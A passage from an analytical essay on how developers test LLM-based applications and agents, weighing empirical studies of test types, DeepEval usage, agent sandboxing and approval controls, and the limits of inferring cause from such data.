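| Kind of test | What it checks | Frameworks | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Whether a result meets a stated condition | 81.5% | 72.9% |
| Negative test | Whether the program handles errors or bad input | 27.4% | 22.9% |
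| Membership test | Whether the output contains an expected item | 15.9% | 21.6% |
| DeepEval | Whether the output meets a criterion such as relevance | 0.0% | 1.1% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one function can contain several kinds of test. The 1.1% is about four functions. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is probably between 0.4% and 2.7%.

DeepEval looks much more popular when measured by stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) lists 5,100 stars for it, compared with 5,600 for Promptfoo and 4,300 for Giskard, two other testing tools. But stars are only bookmarks, so counting them would greatly overstate how often developers use DeepEval in their tests.

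The 1.1% could equally understate how many projects use DeepEval. The applications average about 253 test functions each. If every project had three DeepEval tests and 250 ordinary ones, DeepEval would still account for only 1.2% of the total. The sample can't rule this out. Ten large projects contain about 70% of all the functions, and Hasan and colleagues sampled in proportion to size, so only about 115 of the 382 sampled functions would have come from the other 429 projects.

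The search also covered only Python functions in files with conventional test names. A developer who runs an evaluation in the Foundry or Bedrock web interface may create no such file, and companies keep most of their product code private. The study shows that DeepEval made up very little of this kind of testing, but not how many companies use packaged evaluators elsewhere.

The paper also found that more than 70% of testing effort went to predictable parts of the software, such as tools and workflows. Less than 5% went to the part where the model plans what to do, and prompts appeared in only about 1% of tests. The developers hardly used packaged metrics, yet they concentrated on what was easy to test. Some may have evaluated their models separately, but this is still a reason not to blame every gap in testing on a menu.

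Writing a test by hand doesn't avoid the weaknesses of packaged metrics. A test that checks whether an answer contains "30 days" would pass the wrong answer "You can't return anything within 30 days", just as Bedrock's factual-knowledge test gives credit for an expected word in a false sentence.

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps in 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 GitHub stars. They reviewed documentation and settings as well as tests. Most testing covered basic functions, and few tests dealt with hostile input or failures that develop over several steps.

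Many projects instead limited what an agent could do. In 148 of them, a model could run commands that might alter the computer it was running on. Of those, 137 had some form of approval or authorization, and 103 could isolate the agent from the rest of the machine. The retailer could similarly require a member of staff to approve every refund, which might prevent more harm than another evaluator but wouldn't appear in a count of metrics. Dai and colleagues recorded whether such controls existed, but didn't test whether they worked or count the use of packaged evaluators.

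### Why these studies cannot settle cause

No published study appears to have recorded what the same teams measured before and after they gained access to an evaluation menu, and no published experiment appears to have varied a platform's preselected evaluators. The vendors hold the most useful records, but Microsoft's published totals are too broad to help.

Without a record of what teams measured earlier, even a clear difference between them would be ambiguous. If a survey found that teams with a vendor's menu measured three qualities on average and teams without one measured six, the menu might have led its users to drop three. But teams with little time or expertise may be the most likely to choose a menu, and they might have measured nothing without it, in which case the menu would have added three qualities.

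A metric's name doesn't show where a team got it either. F1 is on Bedrock's and Foundry's menus, but a data scientist can calculate it in one line of code and may have used it for years. A testing tool's files may not help. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* points out that Promptfoo and DeepEval have no explicit way to link an evaluation to its goal, so their saved settings would show which metrics a team used but not what it wanted to learn.

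Researchers could use public code to answer a narrower question. They could find projects that used Microsoft's Python evaluation library both before and after it gained default pass marks, and count how many set their own. If nearly all kept Microsoft's number, that would be good evidence that the default persists among developers who share their code. To find out whether the default had displaced a better standard, they would also need to know how those projects judged their scores before the change.
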